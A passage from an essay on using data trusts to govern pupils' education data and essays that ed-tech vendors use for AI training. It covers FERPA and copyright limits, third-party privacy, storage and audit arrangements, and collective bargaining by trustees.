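People can only place rights in trust if they have them, and the Data Trusts Initiative notes that these rights differ between countries. In the United States, schools keep pupils' records, and FERPA gives families some rights over those records but not ownership. A pupil usually owns the copyright in her essay, and trustees can hold copyright. But they might not be able to use it to stop AI training if a court decided that the training was fair use, and copyright wouldn't cover her grades or log-ins.

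This is a serious problem for a trust that parents try to set up without the school. It matters less for the district's trust, which gets its power from a clause in the vendor's contract. But the district could leave that clause out of its next contract, so it should promise in the trust's founding document to include it in every new one. A determined district could still buy software without telling the trustees.

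Essays also contain information about other people. Delacroix and Lawrence discuss this problem with genetic data, which reveals something about a person's relatives, and they don't claim that trusts solve it. If a pupil writes about her father's prison sentence, she can't really consent on his behalf to sharing that information. Trustees could protect him by excluding essays about family life, whereas with a consent form, normally only the pupil or the parent who happened to open it would decide.

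### One store or many

A trust that collected every essay in one place would give thieves a better target. inBloom also put many districts' records on a shared platform. It had no trustees answerable to families, who couldn't get even one parent onto its board. Trustees would have given families someone to hold to account, but a breach would have been just as damaging.

The Ada Lovelace Institute expects most trusts to avoid this by leaving data where it is and managing only the rights to it. The Digital Futures Commission (2022) observes that private organisations already hold most education data, so the district's trust wouldn't need to create another copy. But the essays would stay on the vendor's computers, and the trustees couldn't see what happens to them without an audit. Zhao points out that few specialist tools exist for tracking who has used data and for what purpose. Until better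 ones exist, the audit clause in the contract will be more useful than any software the trust could buy.

### What trustees can do that families can't

A family that dislikes the vendor's terms can only accept or refuse them, while trustees can offer the vendor 38,000 essays on condition that it accepts an auditor, and withhold them all if it doesn't. Trustees can also bargain over things a family can't change by refusing to share data, such as whether schools may use a predicted grade to keep a pupil out of an advanced class. A ban on that practice would benefit pupils whose essays never trained the model as much as anyone else.

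Trustees can also avoid the trap in which each student accepts £2 for privacy they value at £10. Because trustees decide for all students at once, they would weigh the £2 against the full £10 and refuse.

The universities that objected to Turnitin's licence and the million English patients all refused collectively without a trust. If families only want to stop something, a campaign or a ban may be enough, without the yearly expense of a lawyer. A trust is worth the expense if they want to allow some training and have somebody monitor the vendor afterwards. One district may be too small to bargain this way, since a vendor with hundreds of customers can do without 38,000 essays more easily than the district can replace a tool its teachers rely on.
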